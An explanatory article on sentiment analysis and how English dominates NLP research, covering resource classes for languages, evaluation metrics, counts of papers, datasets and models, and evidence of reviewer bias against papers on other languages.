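# English dominance in sentiment analysis and language technology research, and its costs for speakers of low-resource languages

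## Sentiment analysis and the meaning of "low-resource language"

Sentiment analysis is the automatic detection of opinion and emotion in text. A program takes a product review, social media post or news comment and labels it, most often as positive, neutral or negative, or scores how positive it is. The field is part of natural language processing (NLP), which builds computer systems to analyse or produce human language, and it took shape around 2000 with work on customer reviews. People speak some 7,000 languages, but much of the research has dealt with English, and systems for other languages tend to be less accurate, as Mohammad noted in *Sentiment Analysis* (2020). NLP researchers usually call such a language "low-resource", meaning that it has little digital text, labelled data or software, however many people speak it. Neither "sentiment" nor "low-resource" has a settled meaning, which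 affects what anyone can conclude from comparing languages.

### Three ways to label a review

Suppose a phone review reads, "Not good. The battery died in two days." A program can label it negative in three ways, each requiring different resources in the review's language.

The simplest method uses a sentiment lexicon, a list of words with positive or negative scores. The program looks up each word and adds the scores. If the list has "good" at +1, "died" at −1 and none of the other words, the total is 0 and the program wrongly calls the review neutral. With a rule that "not" reverses the score of the next word, the total becomes −2. Other sentences are harder to handle, such as Mohammad's example "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", which conveys frustration without an openly negative word. A lexicon method therefore needs a scored word list in the language (a few thousand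 entries, if people write it by hand), a way of splitting text into words, and rules for negation. English rules may not help with other languages. Swahili, for example, negates a verb inside the verb (*napenda* is "I like" and *sipendi* is "I do not like"), so a program looking for a separate "not" finds nothing.

A classifier learns its own scores from labelled examples. People first read and label a few thousand reviews, and the program then works out which words and short phrases go with which label. If "not good" occurs in 50 of the training reviews and 47 of those are negative, the phrase counts heavily towards "negative" without anyone writing a rule. *Sentiment Analysis in Digital Spaces* (Äyräväinen, Hinds and Davidson, 2023), which examined 38 reviews covering 2,275 studies, found that two methods of this kind, support vector machines and naive Bayes, were the most widely reported.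 The difficult part is the labelling, which requires people who read the language well, and they agree with one another much less about emotion than about, say, which words are nouns. Star ratings can stand in for labels where shops collect them, though Äyräväinen and colleagues consider them less reliable than labels on which several readers agree.

With a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large text collections to predict text, a user can write an instruction asking whether a review is positive, neutral or negative. NLP researchers call this zero-shot use, because the model gets no labelled examples of the task. The model still needs training text in the language. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft project *BYOL*, set a threshold of 5 million words of web text. They found that below this there is too little text to adapt a model directly and the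 output is unintelligible, so they translate the text into English, run the model on the translation and translate the answer back. Speakers of the language also need to label a test set, because without one nobody knows how often the model is right.

### Uses, and the missing definition

Companies run sentiment analysis on product and hotel reviews to find out what customers dislike. In public health, researchers follow reactions to epidemics, treatments and vaccines. One of the literature reviews that Äyräväinen and colleagues examined covered 21 studies of Twitter posts about Covid-19 vaccines, and 76% of those studies reported more positive than negative sentiment. Another review pooled 74 studies that used social media to predict political behaviour offline. Finance researchers have tried to forecast share prices from tweets and news, and universities have used the same tools on student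 comments.

It is less clear what all these studies measure. In *Reflections on Sentiment/Opinion Analysis*, Li and Hovy (2015) complained that little had been published about what a sentiment or an opinion is. Eight years later, Äyräväinen and colleagues found an explicit definition in only 7 of their 38 reviews. Another 20 implied a definition by saying what the method analyses, variously opinions, emotions, attitudes or feelings. The remaining 11 had a circular definition, an uninformative one or none.

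The gap causes practical problems when people label text. Mohammad gives the example "The war in Syria has created a refugee crisis". The event is bad, but the writer may be a newsreader with no feelings about it, so annotators need to know whether to label the event or the writer's feelings. If a Hausa team labels events and an English team labels writers' feelings, part of any difference between the two scores comes from the instructions. Culture adds to the problem, since words such as "dating" and "alcohol" have much more negative associations in some places than in others.

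### Labelled data, unlabelled data and macro-F1

Labelled data is text that people have marked with the answer a system should give. Unlabelled data is ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, news and forum posts. A language can have plenty of one and little of the other. Unlabelled text became far more valuable with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict missing or following words in a large amount of text. A pretrained model needs fewer labelled examples to learn a task, and if it was trained on several languages, it can apply some of what it learned from one to another.

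To compare systems, researchers run them on a labelled test set. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, misleads when one label is much more common than the rest, and most sentiment studies therefore prefer macro-F1 or something like it. Two quantities go into it. Precision is the share of a system's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the system finds. For each label,

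F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the labels.

Imagine 100 reviews, of which 80 are positive, 10 neutral and 10 negative. A useless program that calls every review positive has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 for "positive" is 0.89 (precision 0.80, recall 1.00), but it scores 0 on the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is 0.89 ÷ 3, or 0.30. A second program makes a real attempt:

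| Label | True cases | Times the program gives it | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 70 | 64 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Negative | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Its accuracy is lower, at 76%, but its macro-F1 is (0.85 + 0.48 + 0.48) ÷ 3 = 0.60, twice that of the first. Papers often multiply the figure by 100 and write 60. Random guessing among three equally common labels scores about 33 on this scale.

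### The six resource classes

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) contains the most widely used ranking of languages by how much data they have. It sorts 2,485 languages into six classes.

| Class | Name | Data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.2 billion |
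| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 30 million |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 5.7 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.8 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 2.2 billion |
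| 5 | The Winners | Plenty of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 contains 88% of the languages and roughly 15% of the speakers. But the speaker figures for the small classes cannot be right. Joshi and colleagues put Amharic (22 million speakers) and Swahili (18 million) in class 2, whose reported total is 5.7 million. Gujarati is in class 1 and has 56 million first-language speakers, nearly twice the total for its class.

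They classified each language by its labelled data, measured by the number of datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA), and its unlabelled data, measured by the number of Wikipedia pages. They counted each dataset as one, whatever its size, because totals of examples are not comparable across tasks. A translation system may need millions of examples, and a question-answering system about 100,000. Because the count includes every kind of dataset, a language's class can be based on speech recordings and treebanks even if the language has no sentiment data.

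The choice of catalogues affects how a language is classed. Both catalogues charge for some of their holdings, which is a handicap for researchers with little money, as Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) point out in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*. When they rebuilt the classes and added datasets from Hugging Face, a free repository, 87 languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Welsh went from class 1 to class 3 and Azerbaijani from 1 to 4. According to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), the size of an African language's Wikipedia is often a poor sign of how much text exists in that language, and a web crawl with reliable language identification is a better one. Keet and Khumalo (2023), in *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks*, estimate that the scheme leaves out about 5,000 languages, including Mpiemo, which already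 had a part-of-speech tagger.

The classes also date from 2020, before LLMs became the usual tool, and the amount of web text in many languages has changed considerably since. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) score 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 for their presence in corpora, models, benchmarks (fixed test sets), grammars, dictionaries and parallel text (text paired with its translation). Where two languages belong to different classes, the one in the higher class has the higher score 96.2% of the time. Scores vary widely within a class. Those in class 0 range from 0 to 60, and 47.3% of its languages now have at least one digital resource. These results call for some caution because a language gets credit for appearing in a model's training data, however little of its text was included. The ranking still seems to hold, but "virtually no data" no longer describes much of class 0.

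### Why researchers dispute the label

Massoud and Ahmadi found that papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, had applied "low-resource" or a similar term to 1,073 languages, whose speakers number from a few hundred to more than a billion. Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, listed Chinese, Arabic and Japanese among the languages so described, and objected to the inclusion of his own language, Finnish. Finnish has about 5 million speakers, but it also has television, novels and schooling up to the doctorate. He argued that in cases like this the material exists, but researchers have not collected it.

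The term "low-resource" is confusing partly because people use it to mean different shortages. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers to see what their authors meant by it. Lack of labelled data was the most common criterion. Others were exclusion from schools and government; a shortage of speakers, linguists or devices; missing grammars and software; and how little say a community has in what gets built. A language can have one of these shortages without the others. Cherokee and Kalaallisut (Greenlandic) are both in class 1. Cherokee is endangered, with around 2,000 speakers, yet it has better digital support than Kalaallisut, which has about 50,000 speakers and is the official language of Greenland. More data would help Kalaallisut, but it would do little about Cherokee's main problem, which is that too few children grow up speaking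 it.

Some languages have no agreed way of being written, so text-based sentiment analysis fails for them before labelling begins. *Not always about you* (Liu, Hatcher and colleagues, 2022) compares two imagined speech communities. "Elephant" has 10 million native speakers and a standard spelling, and gathers 60 hours of recordings in under a year. "Coyote" has a handful of fluent elders and eight competing spellings, and has transcribed 16 hours after five years. Of 163 languages that paper abstracts had called low-resource, Liu and colleagues judged 99 to be like Elephant and 25 like Coyote. A method that works for a "low-resource language" may therefore well have been tried only on a language like Bengali or Danish.

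Researchers who define "low-resource" by the amount of data available measure that data differently. Zamir and colleagues count words of web text and call a language low-resource if it has between 5 million and 2 billion. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project for 1,600 languages, counts parallel documents and sets the range at 40,000 to 1 million. Under an older convention in translation research, any language with more than 1 million was high-resource. The new threshold is 50 million, so a language with 2 million documents has moved from high- to mid-resource even though the amount of data hasn't changed. Speaker numbers can't substitute for these measures, since Icelandic has a strong web presence and Saraiki, with millions of speakers, does not. The way data is labelled can also distort the results. Massoud and Ahmadi give Malay a score of only 24, largely because researchers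 file data from the Malay-Indonesian continuum under the code for Indonesian.

Keet and Khumalo prefer to grade languages by the conditions under which people work on them. Their example is the isiZulu national corpus, which fell behind schedule because text-scanning software made so many errors, a delay that wouldn't show up in a count of datasets. Such software, when tuned to English, can "correct" the isiZulu word *wena* to "wend". Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, rejects placing languages on a single scale, arguing that standardised languages, local languages and the contact languages people use with outsiders serve different purposes, and that a local language need not be on its way to a role like that of English.

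*Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager et al., 2023) takes the more modest position that the term "low-resource" makes sense only relative to a task. That fits sentiment analysis well. Gujarati and Gorontalo, which has about a million native speakers, are both in class 1. When Ranathunga and de Silva gathered their data in late 2021, Google Translate, Facebook and the main multilingual models all covered Gujarati, and none covered Gorontalo. A team working on Gujarati could start from an existing model and spend its money on a good test set, while a team working on Gorontalo would first have had to find enough text.

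## How much of the research is about English

Nobody keeps a register of all NLP research, so estimates of English's share come from samples of literature reviews, conference papers, datasets or models. English is the most common language in each of the main samples, but its share ranges from 22% of the datasets in one sentiment collection to 78% of the papers in a set of large conferences. Part of that difference is real, and the rest comes from what the researchers chose to count and how they treated papers that don't name the language studied.

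### Sentiment studies and sentiment data

Äyräväinen and colleagues give the widest view of sentiment analysis research, examining 38 systematic reviews that cover 2,275 studies. They searched four databases (ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, PsycInfo and Scopus) for reviews available by the end of January 2023, and noted the three most common data languages in each review. English was in the top three in 7 reviews, always in first place, and Chinese was in the top three in 5.

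English ranked first in only seven of the 38 reviews, but most of the reviews could not have added to that count. Fifteen gave no clear information about language, nine were limited to studies of one language other than English (seven Arabic, one Malay, one Spanish), and four were limited to studies of English. The remaining ten were not restricted to a single language in advance and reported the languages they found. English appears in all ten, although three were hard to rank. One of these covered multilingual studies, one covered posts that mix English and an Indian language, and one listed English and Chinese without indicating which was more common.

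These figures can't be turned into a share of the 2,275 studies, because a review of 485 studies counts as much as a review of 10. Äyräväinen and colleagues also accepted only reviews written in English, which excluded, for example, surveys of Chinese sentiment research published in Chinese. This probably makes English look more dominant than it is. The seven Arabic reviews show that Arabic has an active research community, but they can't be used to estimate its size relative to English, because they were designed to find Arabic work.

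Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, gathered 421 studies that apply NLP to students' written comments on teaching, 300 of which do sentiment analysis. They could identify the language of the comments in 195 of the studies. It was English in 89 of these (45.6%) and Chinese in 43 (22.1%).

Less than half of the studies were about English, which is surprisingly low given that the search used only English terms. This is probably because universities study their own students. Of the 284 studies where the number of institutions was clear, 232 used comments from just one. The most common country was China (35 studies), slightly ahead of the United States (31). English was more common among studies that used word lists or hand-written rules (24 of 40, or 60%) than among those that used newer methods (42% to 48%). Of the 17 studies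 that used LLMs, 8 were about English, so the newest models do not seem to have changed the mix much, though the sample is small.

The main uncertainty is that Eicher and da Silva could not establish the language of 226 of the 421 studies. English's share of the total could be anywhere from 21%, if none of those 226 dealt with English, to 75%, if all of them did. They also could not obtain 527 of the 1,484 reports they sought. They used language models for most of the screening and coding, and people checked samples and borderline cases.

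English also has the most labelled sentiment data. For *Massively Multilingual Corpus of Sentiment Datasets and Multi-faceted Sentiment Classification Benchmark*, Augustyniak, Woźniak and colleagues (2023) found 345 sentiment datasets through Google Scholar, the code-sharing site GitHub and Hugging Face. They kept 79, which contain about 6.2 million texts in 27 languages.

| Language | Datasets | Texts | Share of texts |
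|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17 | 2,330,486 | 37.8% |
| Arabic | 9 | 932,075 | 15.1% |
| Spanish | 5 | 418,712 | 6.8% |
| Chinese | 2 | 331,702 | 5.4% |
| German | 6 | 315,887 | 5.1% |
| 22 others | 40 | 1,835,900 | 29.8% |

English has 22% of the datasets but 38% of the texts, because its datasets are larger. It has about 400 times as many texts as Latvian, which has the fewest at 5,790. Nineteen of the 27 languages are European, and none is from sub-Saharan Africa. The English datasets include news, reviews, social media posts and other material, whereas for twelve languages, among them Hindi, Hungarian and Portuguese, the collection has only social media posts. It therefore has no labelled Hindi product reviews for training a program, for example.

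The collection does not include every sentiment dataset, though. Augustyniak and colleagues rejected datasets that took their labels from emoji or from another program, lacked a proper account of the labelling, or had only two labels, positive and negative. These rules are sensible for training a three-way classifier, but they may well affect small languages most, since automatic labels and simple schemes take the least work to produce. A language's absence shows only that no dataset in it was both found and accepted.

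### Conference papers

The most recent large count for NLP as a whole comes from a study of bias among peer reviewers. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) sorted 7,906 papers by the languages they study. The papers come from conferences and reviewing rounds between 2023 and 2025, mainly those of ACL and EMNLP, two of the field's leading conferences.

| Languages studied | Papers | Share |
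|---|---|---|
| English only | 6,152 | 77.8% |
| One other language | 350 | 4.4% |
| Several, at least some of them named | 903 | 11.4% |
| Several, none of them named | 333 | 4.2% |
| None (for example, purely mathematical work) | 168 | 2.1% |

There were almost 18 papers on English alone for each paper on a single other language. Of the 350 papers on a single language other than English, 178 were on Chinese, which leaves 172, or 2.2% of the total, for all the other languages. Arabic had 27, German 18, Korean 16, Japanese 14 and Bengali 11. The six-class ranking by Joshi and colleagues puts German and Japanese in class 5, the "Winners", along with English, even though German's paper count is much closer to Bengali's than to English's.

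A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted the papers. When an abstract mentioned no language but named a well-known English benchmark, such as the question-answering test SQuAD, Barkhordar and colleagues counted the paper as English. This is reasonable because the experiments described in the abstract were in English, but some of these papers may report tests in other languages after the abstract. The model's answers matched human labels for 93 of 100 papers, and most of its mistakes involved papers that use English without saying so or multilingual papers with an unclear list of languages. If 7% of all the papers were misclassified, and all of those were wrongly counted as English, about 5,600 English-only papers would remain, or 71%. This is only a rough check, because a sample of 100 is small and the people who labelled it presumably followed the same rule about English benchmarks.

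Most of the papers were also accepted, since conferences seldom publish reviews of rejected work. If reviewers are harder on papers about languages other than English, as Barkhordar and colleagues argue, papers about English make up a smaller share of submissions than of published papers.

Applied sentiment research is probably more diverse than NLP in general to some extent, but the 46% for student feedback and the 78% here are not directly comparable. Eicher and da Silva left out studies whose language they couldn't determine, while Barkhordar and colleagues assigned many such papers to English. If Eicher and da Silva had counted all their unclear studies as English, their figure would have risen by about 30 percentage points to 75%, almost the same as the conference figure. That would surely have been wrong for some of them, given how many of the studies come from China.

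### How uneven the whole distribution is

English's share is only one part of the picture. If English has 80% of the papers, the other 20% could go to one language or to a hundred. Joshi and colleagues wanted a single number for the whole spread, and used entropy, a measure from information theory. For a given conference and year, they counted how many papers mention each language, then divided by the total number of mentions so that the shares add up to 1. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

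H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is 0 if papers mention only one language, and it rises as the mentions spread out.

If a conference has four languages with shares of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the four terms are 0.18, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.15, and the entropy is 0.71. If each language had 25%, the entropy would be 1.39. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives a number that is easier to interpret, the number of equally common languages that would produce the same entropy. This is 4 for the even conference and about 2 for the uneven one, so by this measure the uneven conference is only about as diverse as one split evenly between two languages.

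Joshi and colleagues applied the measure to 11 venues, using papers going back to 1990 for most of them. The most diverse were LREC, a conference on language data and its evaluation, and the small workshops that run alongside the main conferences. The researchers also ranked the languages at each venue by number of mentions and calculated a typical rank for each resource class, using an average that gives most weight to the highest ranks. At ACL the typical rank was 3 for class 5, 20 for class 4, 63 for class 3, 157 for class 2 and 725 for class 0, the languages with no data. At LREC the typical rank was clearly better for class 3 (45) and class 2 (104), but worse for class 0 (811).

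Entropy has a serious weakness when it is calculated from mentions, because a paper can mention a language without studying it. If 100 papers mention only English, the entropy is 0. If one of them then adds a list of 100 other languages that its model supposedly handles, English has 100 of the 200 mentions and each other language has one. The entropy rises to 3.0, equivalent to 20 equally common languages, though the other 99 papers have not changed. Mentions also undercount English, because a paper on English is not counted if it never uses the word "English". Both errors make a conference look more diverse than it is.

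Models and datasets avoid some of these problems, since somebody has to build them. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, looked at what Hugging Face lists for each of 6,003 languages, using archived copies of the site from December of each year between 2020 and 2025. They found that the number of models roughly follows a power law. If k is a language's rank, it has about

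C ÷ k^α

models, where C is a constant and the exponent α sets how steeply the numbers fall. For roughly the first 116 languages, α is 0.89, which means that a language has about 54% as many models as one ranked twice as high. After that α is 1.69, and the figure drops to 31%. The change comes around Maithili, a language of India and Nepal. Most languages above that point are official languages of a state or an international body, with schools, publishers and administrations behind them. English does not fit the curve at all. It has about ten times as many models as its rank would predict.

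Another measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every language has the same amount and close to 1 if one language has nearly everything. Occhini and colleagues put it at 0.910 when they counted every system. That count credits a multilingual model to every language listed in its description, and there can be a hundred of them. When they excluded multilingual systems, the coefficient was 0.966. Much of what small languages appear to have therefore consists of systems built for many languages at once.

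The number of speakers explains little of this. Among languages with at least one model, Occhini and colleagues found that speaker numbers account for about 30% of the variation in model numbers (R² = 0.304, with both on a logarithmic scale). A language with ten times as many speakers tends to have only about twice as many models. Nigerian Pidgin has around 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton has around 200,000 speakers and Igbo around 31 million, but they have the same number of models. Many of the languages that have more models than their speaker numbers would suggest are European, including Finnish, several Saami languages and Latin. Joshi and colleagues had earlier made the same point about labelled data. By their figures, Dutch has 29 million native speakers and Somali has 18 million, but the two catalogues they used held 69 datasets with Dutch and 2 with Somali.

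None of this shows how good the models are. As Occhini and colleagues point out, a listing on Hugging Face means that somebody made an effort for a language, but the result may be poor or may not work at all. To get closer to measuring quality, they searched NLP papers published since 2013 for benchmarks in each language. When languages are ranked by number of models, the chance of having even one benchmark falls below 50% at rank 196. Their search was strict and certainly missed some benchmarks, but most languages beyond that rank seem to have no published standard test of whether the listed models work.

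### Whether the concentration is growing

The evidence on how English's share of research has changed is weaker than the evidence on how large it is, and some of it conflicts. Joshi and colleagues found that entropy rose markedly in the 2010s at ACL, EMNLP, LREC and NAACL, the North American conference, but not at the other venues. They thought interest in cross-lingual methods might explain the rise. This is plausible, but papers on such methods are also the most likely to list many languages, so the rise may overstate how much work was done on languages other than English.

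Occhini and colleagues reach a much gloomier conclusion for the years since 2020. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a single year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four a year on average, and they describe the gap as widening exponentially. The gap has certainly widened in absolute terms, but it would do so even if every language grew at the same rate, since doubling both 1,000 and 10 adds 990 to the difference. One of their yearly statistics measures how far the counts depart from a simple power law with an exponent of 1, in which the second language has half as many models as the first, the third has a third as many, and so on. The departure grew from 0.417 in 2020 to 1.130 in 2023, then shrank to 0.668 in 2024. This statistic does not measure inequality directly, but it suggests a less steady process than "exponential" implies.

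The sharpest disagreement concerns hate speech detection, a task close to sentiment analysis in which a program flags attacks on people for their religion, ethnicity, gender or other identity. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) found 75 available datasets in eight widely spoken languages, including 29 in English, 12 in Arabic, and 7 each in Spanish and German. They reported that English's share had fallen steadily from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) collected 135 datasets in 36 languages, including 55 in English and 8 each in Italian and German. They looked for the same decline but found that English's share was stable in every year for which they had more than three datasets. They suggested that the scope and method of the two searches might explain the difference.

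A simpler explanation is that Tonneau and colleagues' figures are calculated differently. The 39% they give for 2023 is also English's share of all 75 datasets (29 ÷ 75), so their series seems to be cumulative, with each year's figure including everything published up to then. A cumulative share can fall for years while the yearly share stays constant. Suppose that researchers publish two datasets in 2016, both in English, and then ten a year, four of them in English. The yearly share is 40% from 2017 onwards, but the cumulative share falls from 100% in 2016 to 50% in 2017, 45% in 2018 and 42% in 2023, because the first two datasets become a smaller part of the total. If that is what happened, both teams' numbers are right, and English has had roughly two-fifths of new datasets for most of the period.

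The searches also differ. Tonneau and colleagues ran a separate Google search for each of their eight languages and found 12 Arabic datasets. Wang and colleagues supplemented an existing catalogue with a search for English keywords and found only 5, although their total was larger. A search that does not target particular languages therefore probably misses a good deal of non-English work. But Tonneau and colleagues covered only those eight languages, which excluded Italian, tied for second place in the later survey. They also kept only datasets they could obtain, and they failed to get half of the Indonesian ones and 38% of the Portuguese ones. Neither figure is therefore a reliable share of all hate speech datasets. English's presence is also somewhat larger than the 55 suggests, because Wang and colleagues list another nine datasets of code-switched text, all of which mix English with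 another language.

### Unnamed languages and uncounted papers

Researchers who build a sentiment classifier for Hausa normally put "Hausa" in the paper's title, but those who build one for English often just call it a sentiment classifier. The linguist Emily Bender objected to this habit in a 2019 article on what researchers now call the Bender rule, that papers should name the language they study, even if it is English. When a paper leaves English unnamed, readers can easily mistake a finding about English for one about language in general.

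Failing to name the language studied also makes counts of papers less reliable. Occhini and colleagues could match 18,183 papers in the ACL Anthology to 328 languages, but they turned to Hugging Face instead, partly because many authors don't say what language they worked on, a problem for which they cite Bender's article. Barkhordar and colleagues labelled 333 conference papers as multilingual without named languages. The abstracts of these papers may promise "101 languages" or simply "multilingual" results, so readers can't tell from them which languages to count.

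Even when a paper names English as its language, it may not specify which countries' English it covers. Tonneau and colleagues identified the author's country for 50,116 tweets in English hate speech datasets, and most of the authors were in the United States or the United Kingdom. They could locate only 8% of the posts in the English datasets they surveyed, so the exact proportions are uncertain. But much of the research counted as English may reflect little of how people write English in other countries.

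The other large omission is research published outside international venues. Joshi and colleagues analysed 11 international venues, including ACL, LREC and the journal *Computational Linguistics*, and the count by Barkhordar and colleagues also covers international conferences. Neither study includes papers given at national conferences or published in Chinese, Japanese or Portuguese journals. Those papers are presumably much less often about English, so the 78% is likely to be too high for NLP research worldwide, but no one knows by how much. Consistent with this, Eicher and da Silva searched general indexes such as Google Scholar and OpenAlex and found a lower share, even though they used English search terms. Companies' unpublished work is also missing, and it is harder to guess whether that makes the figure too high or too low. The international conferences still have an influence out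 of proportion to their size because, as Joshi and colleagues note, they attract the attention of industry and governments, and money for particular technologies tends to follow.

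## Why researchers keep choosing English

Researchers choose English partly because so many others chose it before them. Suppose a doctoral student has a new method for classifying sentiment. In English, she can download several labelled datasets, run the method and compare the result with published scores on the same test set. In Gorontalo, she would have to find text, pay people to label it, and run other researchers' methods herself to get scores for comparison. The English paper costs less, and reviewers can tell from one table whether the method is an improvement. If a conference accepts the paper and others cite it, more researchers will test their methods on the same data. When scores get so high that the test no longer separates good systems from bad ones, someone builds a harder test, probably in English again, and the next student has even more reason to choose English.

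This explanation combines four claims: that English is cheaper to study, that papers on it are easier to publish, that they earn more citations, and that researchers therefore create more English data. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

### Data and prestige

English is easier to study, but Søgaard (2022), in *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?*, doubts that a shortage of data in other languages is the main reason for its dominance, and points to prestige. The ACL's wiki, for instance, ranked "state-of-the-art" part-of-speech taggers, which label words as nouns, verbs and so on, by their performance on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. It also used English data to rank systems for question answering and other tasks, so researchers who wanted a place on the list had to work on English, even if their systems performed well in another language, such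 as Czech.

He also argues that at least the hundred biggest languages have enough text to train a model like GPT-2, an early language model that learned from 40 GB of text. He bases this on an estimate that each of these languages has more than two million web pages. A language with only two million pages would need about 20 KB of text on each, or over 3,000 English words, to reach 40 GB, so the claim probably overstates how much text the smaller languages have. It is much stronger for a well-resourced language like German, so a lack of data can hardly explain why Barkhordar and colleagues found so few papers that study only German.

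English benchmarks also influence which methods researchers develop. Ruder (2020), in *Why You Should Do NLP Beyond English*, argued that the field had overfitted to English, favouring methods that work well only with large amounts of data. N-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, do much worse in languages with many word forms and fairly free word order. A researcher who tries a popular method on such a language may get disappointing results, which makes working on languages other than English riskier as well as more expensive.

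### Citations and the number of languages

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, tested whether papers that cover more languages earn more citations. They searched the ACL Anthology, which held more than 60,000 papers, for language names and took citation counts from the search engine Semantic Scholar. Age and venue affect citations, so they converted each count into a percentile among papers from the same year and event. They then predicted the percentile from

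f(L) + α + βL,

where L is the number of languages in the paper, f is a curve shared by all papers, and α and β are a starting level and a slope that can differ between research areas. If covering more languages generally helped or hurt, a model with f should predict citations better than one without it. The two models differed by only 0.9 points on a measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 0.6, which is too little to matter.

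Blasi and colleagues conclude that researchers get little or no extra academic reward for working on more than one language. Since each additional language takes more work, researchers have a reason to stick with one. But the test compares papers only by how many languages they cover, so it treats a paper on English alone the same as a paper on Turkish alone. It therefore does not show that English papers earn more citations than others, although Søgaard cites the study as showing that papers on other languages get fewer.

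The method could also have missed a real effect. If papers on small languages mostly appear at workshops that few people follow, comparing them with other papers from the same workshops makes their citation counts look normal. The model without f kept a separate slope for each research area, and those slopes could have absorbed part of a general trend. As with the entropy figures in the previous section, a paper may name a language without studying it.

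### Wealth and the number of papers

Blasi and colleagues also compared how well a language's number of users and their approximate gross domestic product (GDP) predict how many papers it has. They gave each language a share of national GDP equal to its speakers' share of the population. Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers, for example, make up about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so Nahuatl gets 1.3% of Mexico's GDP.

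Many languages have no papers at all, so the model has one part for the excess of zeros and another for the number of papers. Each part could use GDP, users or neither, which made nine combinations. Five of them show the pattern:

| Predictor of the number of papers | Predictor of the excess zeros | Points behind the best model |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | GDP | 0 |
| GDP | Users | 20.2 |
| Users | GDP | 31.9 |
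| Users | Users | 69.8 |
| Neither | Neither | 437.1 |

GDP is clearly a better predictor than the number of users, since the gap between them is 69.8 points with a standard error of 13.2. But the number of users is a good predictor too, accounting for 84% of the improvement from the model with no information to the best one (367 of 437 points). Occhini and colleagues found a weaker relationship between the numbers of speakers and models, perhaps because they included only languages with at least one model. Including the many small languages with no models makes speaker numbers look more informative.

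These results are correlations. Blasi and colleagues say that a full account of the causes is beyond their study, though they also suggest that economic power "drives" development. Companies may well pay for research on languages whose speakers have money to spend. But rich countries also have more digital text and more universities, whose staff often study their own languages. Either could produce the same pattern without anyone choosing a language because its speakers are rich. The two predictors are also hard to separate, because a language's GDP in this study is roughly its number of speakers multiplied by the average income of their country. That average will be too high for a minority that is poorer than the rest of the population. Following languages over time would give stronger evidence, for example by showing whether research increases after incomes rise or a government starts a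 funding programme.

### What reviewers write about other languages

Barkhordar and colleagues looked for bias in peer review, which they define as judging a paper by the language it studies rather than by its scientific merit. Whether a comment is biased depends on what the paper claims. A reviewer can reasonably ask for tests in more languages if a paper presents a method for all languages, but can't reasonably insist on results in Japanese if the paper sets out only to study Korean.

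The researchers used language models to find likely cases of bias in 11,680 reviews, then added other comments for balance. At least three people with a strong NLP background labelled each excerpt, and could consult the full paper and the other reviews. They agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the 529 excerpts in the final set, 73 show negative bias, 17 positive bias and 439 none. These counts do not measure how common bias is, because the researchers deliberately searched for likely cases.

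To estimate that, they tested six language models as detectors. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a macro-F1 of 87.4. The runner-up scored 79.8, and a program that always answers "no bias" scores 30.2. Gemini missed biased comments more often than it raised false alarms. Its score may be slightly too high, because the researchers refined the instructions in several rounds and report results on the whole annotated set. They then ran the detector on 15,645 reviews of the 7,906 papers whose languages they had counted.

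| Languages studied | Reviews | Reviews with bias | Share | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 45 | 0.37% | 43 | 2 |
| One other language | 676 | 100 | 14.8% | 71 | 31 |
| Several, at least some named | 1,913 | 80 | 4.2% | 51 | 31 |
| Several, none named | 595 | 2 | 0.3% | 1 | 1 |
| None | 336 | 1 | 0.3% | 1 | 0 |

(A few reviews contain both kinds of bias.)

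The rate for papers on a single language other than English is 40 times the rate for English papers. For negative comments alone, the rates are 10.5% and 0.35% respectively, a ratio of about 30. At those rates, if three reviewers judge a paper independently, it has a 28% chance of receiving at least one such negative comment if it studies another language, and a 1% chance if it studies English.

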